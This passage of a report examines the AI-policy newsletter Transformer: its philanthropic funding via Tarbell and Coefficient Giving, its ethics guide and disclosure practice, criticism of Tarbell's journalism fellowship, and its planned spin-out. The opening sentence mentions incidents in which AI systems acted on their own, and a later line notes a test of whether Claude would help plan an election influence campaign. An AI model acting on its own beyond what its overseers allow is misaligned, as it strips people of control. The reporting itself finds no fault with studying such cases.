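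Other things had also changed by the autumn. In the same briefing, Hashim blamed the super PAC's troubles mainly on the public, which wanted regulation after several incidents in which AI systems had acted on their own. He also blamed the super PAC's partisan moves and money from AI safety donors, including OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Transformer probably gave OpenAI's staff facts and arguments to use against Brockman's donation, but they might well have objected anyway.

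## Funding, independence and the separation from Tarbell

One foundation has paid for most of Transformer's work, which raises the question of how much say the foundation has over the outlet. Transformer asked the same question about donors in its reporting on Leading the Future.

### Who pays

Transformer is free to read and funded by philanthropy. It is a project of Tarbell, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, a guide dated 8 September 2025, says that the outlet does not "currently" accept advertising or sponsorship, does not run paid opinion pieces, and would never take money from a company to write about it.

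Neither Transformer nor its funders seem to have published its budget, so the best figures are for Tarbell as a whole. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 in income from 11 funders from 2022 to 2026. Five grants from Coefficient Giving make up $23.1 million (89%) of that. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million, including $807,000 in September 2026 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave about $593,000, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, gave $150,000.

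The total is slightly off because it includes six gifts, worth $28,650 together, that Tarbell has since returned. Tarbell had raised them on Manifund's fundraising site. In a September 2026 update to its appeal there, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, it explained that it objected to Manifund hiring Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The database also omits several donors listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Coefficient Giving's real share may therefore be a little below 89%, but no other donor is likely to have given nearly as much.

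It is unclear how much of Tarbell's funding reached Transformer. Transformer's staff page lists six people, and it offered its policy reporter at least $90,000 a year, so it probably costs several hundred thousand dollars a year to run. That would be a small part of what Tarbell has received.

The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a $575,000 grant for the Tarbell Fellowship to Training for Good, an organisation that supported the fellowship before Tarbell took its present form. It later raised the grant to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. None of the money was for Transformer. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in a programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", which is a different aim from supporting journalism for its own sake.

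### The ethics guide

Transformer's ethics guide begins with the same core views as its About page, that transformative AI may be close and could pose serious risks to society. Beyond that, the staff say they want vigorous debate and consider "deep uncertainty" the only correct response to the current state of AI. Writers may share their own opinions, and they do not all agree.

At launch, Hashim called for AI regulation and closer scrutiny of the industry. Neither demand is among the guide's core views, all of which an opponent of regulation could accept. It makes sense for a publication with several writers not to bind them all to the editor's politics. But readers who rely on the guide will get a poor idea of what they are subscribing to, because Hashim's signed essays still argue for tougher laws.

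Transformer's About page mentions Hashim's job at the Centre for Effective Altruism but not his advice to AI safety organisations, which he had disclosed at launch.

The guide's central promise is that funders have no part in choosing stories and do not review or influence their content, conclusions or framing. When Transformer reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one, it will disclose the relationship. The guide also promises independence from Tarbell, but that separation was less complete, because Hashim was still on Tarbell's leadership team in mid-October 2026. His position there helped him resist interference, but it also gave him a stake in Tarbell's reputation and its relations with donors.

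Transformer's staff may not own or bet on shares in individual companies it covers, or own AI-related funds, although broad index funds are allowed. They pay their own way at corporate events and refuse gifts worth more than about $50. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, but may still write about its competitors or the wider industry with a disclosure in the article.

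The guide requires disclosure only of romantic and financial ties, and specifically excludes friendships. Many people in AI safety know one another, have worked together or have advised the same organisations, so the rule leaves out some of the ties that readers might most want to know about. Hashim would not have to disclose his past advisory work, or that he co-wrote an article with Garrison Lovely, whose Semafor report he later cited as evidence of Transformer's influence.

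Freelancers are exempt from the ban on owning shares. They must tell their editor about possible conflicts, and the editor "may decide" to inform readers. This is a weak rule for a publication that depends heavily on outside writers.

Under its guide, Transformer should tell anyone it criticises about the claims before publication, give them a chance to answer, and reflect relevant responses fairly. It did this in its June 2026 article on the super PAC Leading the Future, which included replies from the group and from OpenAI. *Lies and deception*, published the year before the guide, is less consistent with the rule, because Hashim and Lovely did not mention asking Fei-Fei Li for a response.

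Transformer's interviews are on the record unless both sides agree otherwise beforehand. Sources cannot approve on-the-record quotations or see drafts, though a reporter may check technical details with them. Transformer will not describe a company's press officer as "a source familiar".

The staff use AI tools for research, drafting and editing. They say that the reporting and ideas are their own and that AI output goes through the usual fact-checking and editing. They do not promise to label articles that AI helped draft, so readers cannot tell how much of the wording AI wrote.

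The date on the guide is also unreliable. The guide is marked as last updated on 8 September 2025, but it uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the foundation adopted later that autumn, and lists contact details for Veronica Irwin, who joined in February 2026. The rest of the wording may also have changed since the relaunch.

### Disclosure in practice

Hashim followed the disclosure rule in the week of the relaunch, in *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, his assessment of a bill that would let companies apply for exemptions from federal AI rules. He quoted Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, who had said the bill would make any AI regulation passed by Congress irrelevant. Hashim thought Kleinman was "perhaps overstating it" but "directionally correct", and immediately added in brackets that the institute funded Transformer's publisher.

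The rule worked as it should here, because the disclosure was next to the quotation, where readers needed it, and Hashim did not simply repeat the funder's position. He also liked parts of the bill, including its provisions on risk assessment and transparency. The institute's $150,000 is a small sum, about 0.6% of the grants in Manifund's database, and Hashim did not give the amount.

Another item in the same issue shows the rule's limits. The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to countries such as China, and Nvidia had described its supporters as "AI doomers" with links to effective altruism. Transformer pointed out that the supporters included many traditional China hawks, but did not mention that its main funder has close links to effective altruism. The guide did not require a disclosure, because Nvidia had named a movement and not a funder, but one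 would have helped readers weigh Transformer's response.

The same gap affects coverage of Anthropic. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), Semafor's media editor described Open Philanthropy as having ties to the company. Under the guide, Transformer has to disclose a funder's role only when it covers the funder itself, not when it covers a company the funder has ties to.

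Transformer shows no obvious sign of treating Anthropic gently because of these ties. In the week of 23 October 2026, it published an article by Hashim arguing that Anthropic's leaked AI bill undermined the company's claim to put safety first, and an investigation by Chris Stokel-Walker into whether Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, would help design an election influence campaign. But Hashim criticised the bill for being too weak, and many AI safety donors would probably agree, so an article that seriously annoyed those donors would be a better test of Transformer's independence.

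The relaunch issue also corrected an error from the week before, when Transformer had told readers that California's SB 53 had already passed the state assembly. The guide requires a correction in the next email for significant errors in a newsletter.

### The dispute over Tarbell's fellows

Tarbell's funding became the subject of a public argument in late 2025, after NBC News reported that OpenAI was quietly sending legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was among Tarbell's funders. NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

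NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, although the funding did not make the story wrong. Transformer had already handled the connection better in its relaunch issue.

Around the same time, the conservative Washington Examiner published a broader criticism, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It argued that many of the articles' angles were popular with safety advocates in the effective altruism movement, and that the fellowship gave its tech donors an advantage while newsrooms were cutting jobs. The fellowship had grown from seven people to 16 in a year, and NBC had taken on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

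The review is weak evidence that donors shaped the coverage. The Examiner gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters covering AI. Its examples included stories about deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres. News organisations cover these topics regardless of who funds them, and some have little to do with the catastrophic risks that concern effective altruists most. The Examiner acknowledged that some articles were positive about AI, but said the same reporters often wrote negative ones too.

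Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. He told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions. She described as common sense the foundation's view that AI has great potential but also poses unprecedented risks.

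Tani thought the fellows had done interesting work and broken real scoops, some of them critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to "think twice" about reporters paid by an outside organisation with an ideological view of such a big story, at a time when trust in the media was at a record low. Semafor had itself briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

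The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* extended the argument from journalism ethics to include party politics, citing Moskovitz's large donations to Democrats as one of its main pieces of evidence.

The Examiner and Semafor articles about Tarbell's fellowship do not mention Transformer. Critics of Tarbell's funding seem to have paid little attention to its publication, and some of their arguments would not apply to it. Transformer has its own paid staff, so the complaint that newsrooms accept free labour does not fit. It also declares its outlook to readers who choose to subscribe, so it is not slipping a point of view into a general news organisation. Its About page names its main funder, though people who read only the emails may never see that page. OpenAI's objection to who had paid for the NBC story does apply to Transformer, because anyone who distrusts Tarbell's donors has the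 same reason to distrust Transformer's.

In other ways Transformer is more exposed than the fellows are. A fellow at NBC works under editors whom Tarbell does not pay, and NBC would survive if Tarbell withdrew its money. At Transformer, the same foundation provides most of the money for both reporters and editors. If that funding stopped, the newsroom would have to find another backer quickly or shrink.

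The promise that funders will not interfere also does not cover the more likely way for money to affect coverage, which is that a foundation chooses to support a publication whose outlook it already shares. Hashim took AI risk seriously before Transformer had a newsroom, so his views probably did not come from Coefficient Giving's money, but the money let him hire people and publish much more. Critics could reasonably object to this even if every article were accurate and no funder ever saw a draft.

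### The spin-out

On 23 October 2026, Hashim and colleagues announced that Transformer was spinning out from Tarbell to become an independent organisation. They thanked Tarbell for incubating and publishing it. They also said they had "ambitious 2027 and 2028 growth plans", but did not describe them.

In the announcement, Hashim and colleagues also asked people at foundations and philanthropies who wanted to fund Transformer's policy reporting to contact Hashim. They did not ask readers for money or offer subscriptions, so they seemed to expect the new organisation to depend on large donors, as the old one had.

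They gave no reason for the separation, no completion date and no legal form for the new organisation. Tarbell is a US public charity, according to its fundraising page on Every.org, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, so American donors can deduct their gifts. It also refuses anonymous donations above $10,000. The appeal to foundations suggests the new organisation will be a nonprofit too, but Transformer does not seem to have confirmed this or said whether it will keep Tarbell's limit on anonymous donations. By early December, there seemed to be no public announcement that the separation was complete.

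Leaving Tarbell would give Transformer control of its own budget and, depending on what role Hashim keeps, could mean he no longer serves as both editor and Tarbell leader. Transformer would still depend as much on Coefficient Giving unless it found other large donors. Marcus Abramovitch, who had given Tarbell $7,500, doubted that seeking other donors was worth much effort. He wrote in a 2025 review in Manifund's database that he was "not a fan of trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from outside Open Philanthropy.

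Tarbell's plans may help to explain the timing. Less than three weeks before the announcement, it launched a fund that aims to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants were $250,000 for an investigative team at the American broadcaster NPR and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). Tarbell's priorities include AI policy, lobbying, campaign finance and the leading AI companies, all of which Transformer covers. Owning Transformer while choosing which of its competitors to fund would have been awkward for Tarbell, though neither organisation seems to have given this as the reason.

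An independent Transformer might well qualify for the fund, which accepts applications from new media ventures until 11 December 2026. Tarbell could then still pay some of Transformer's costs, even though it would no longer be the publisher.
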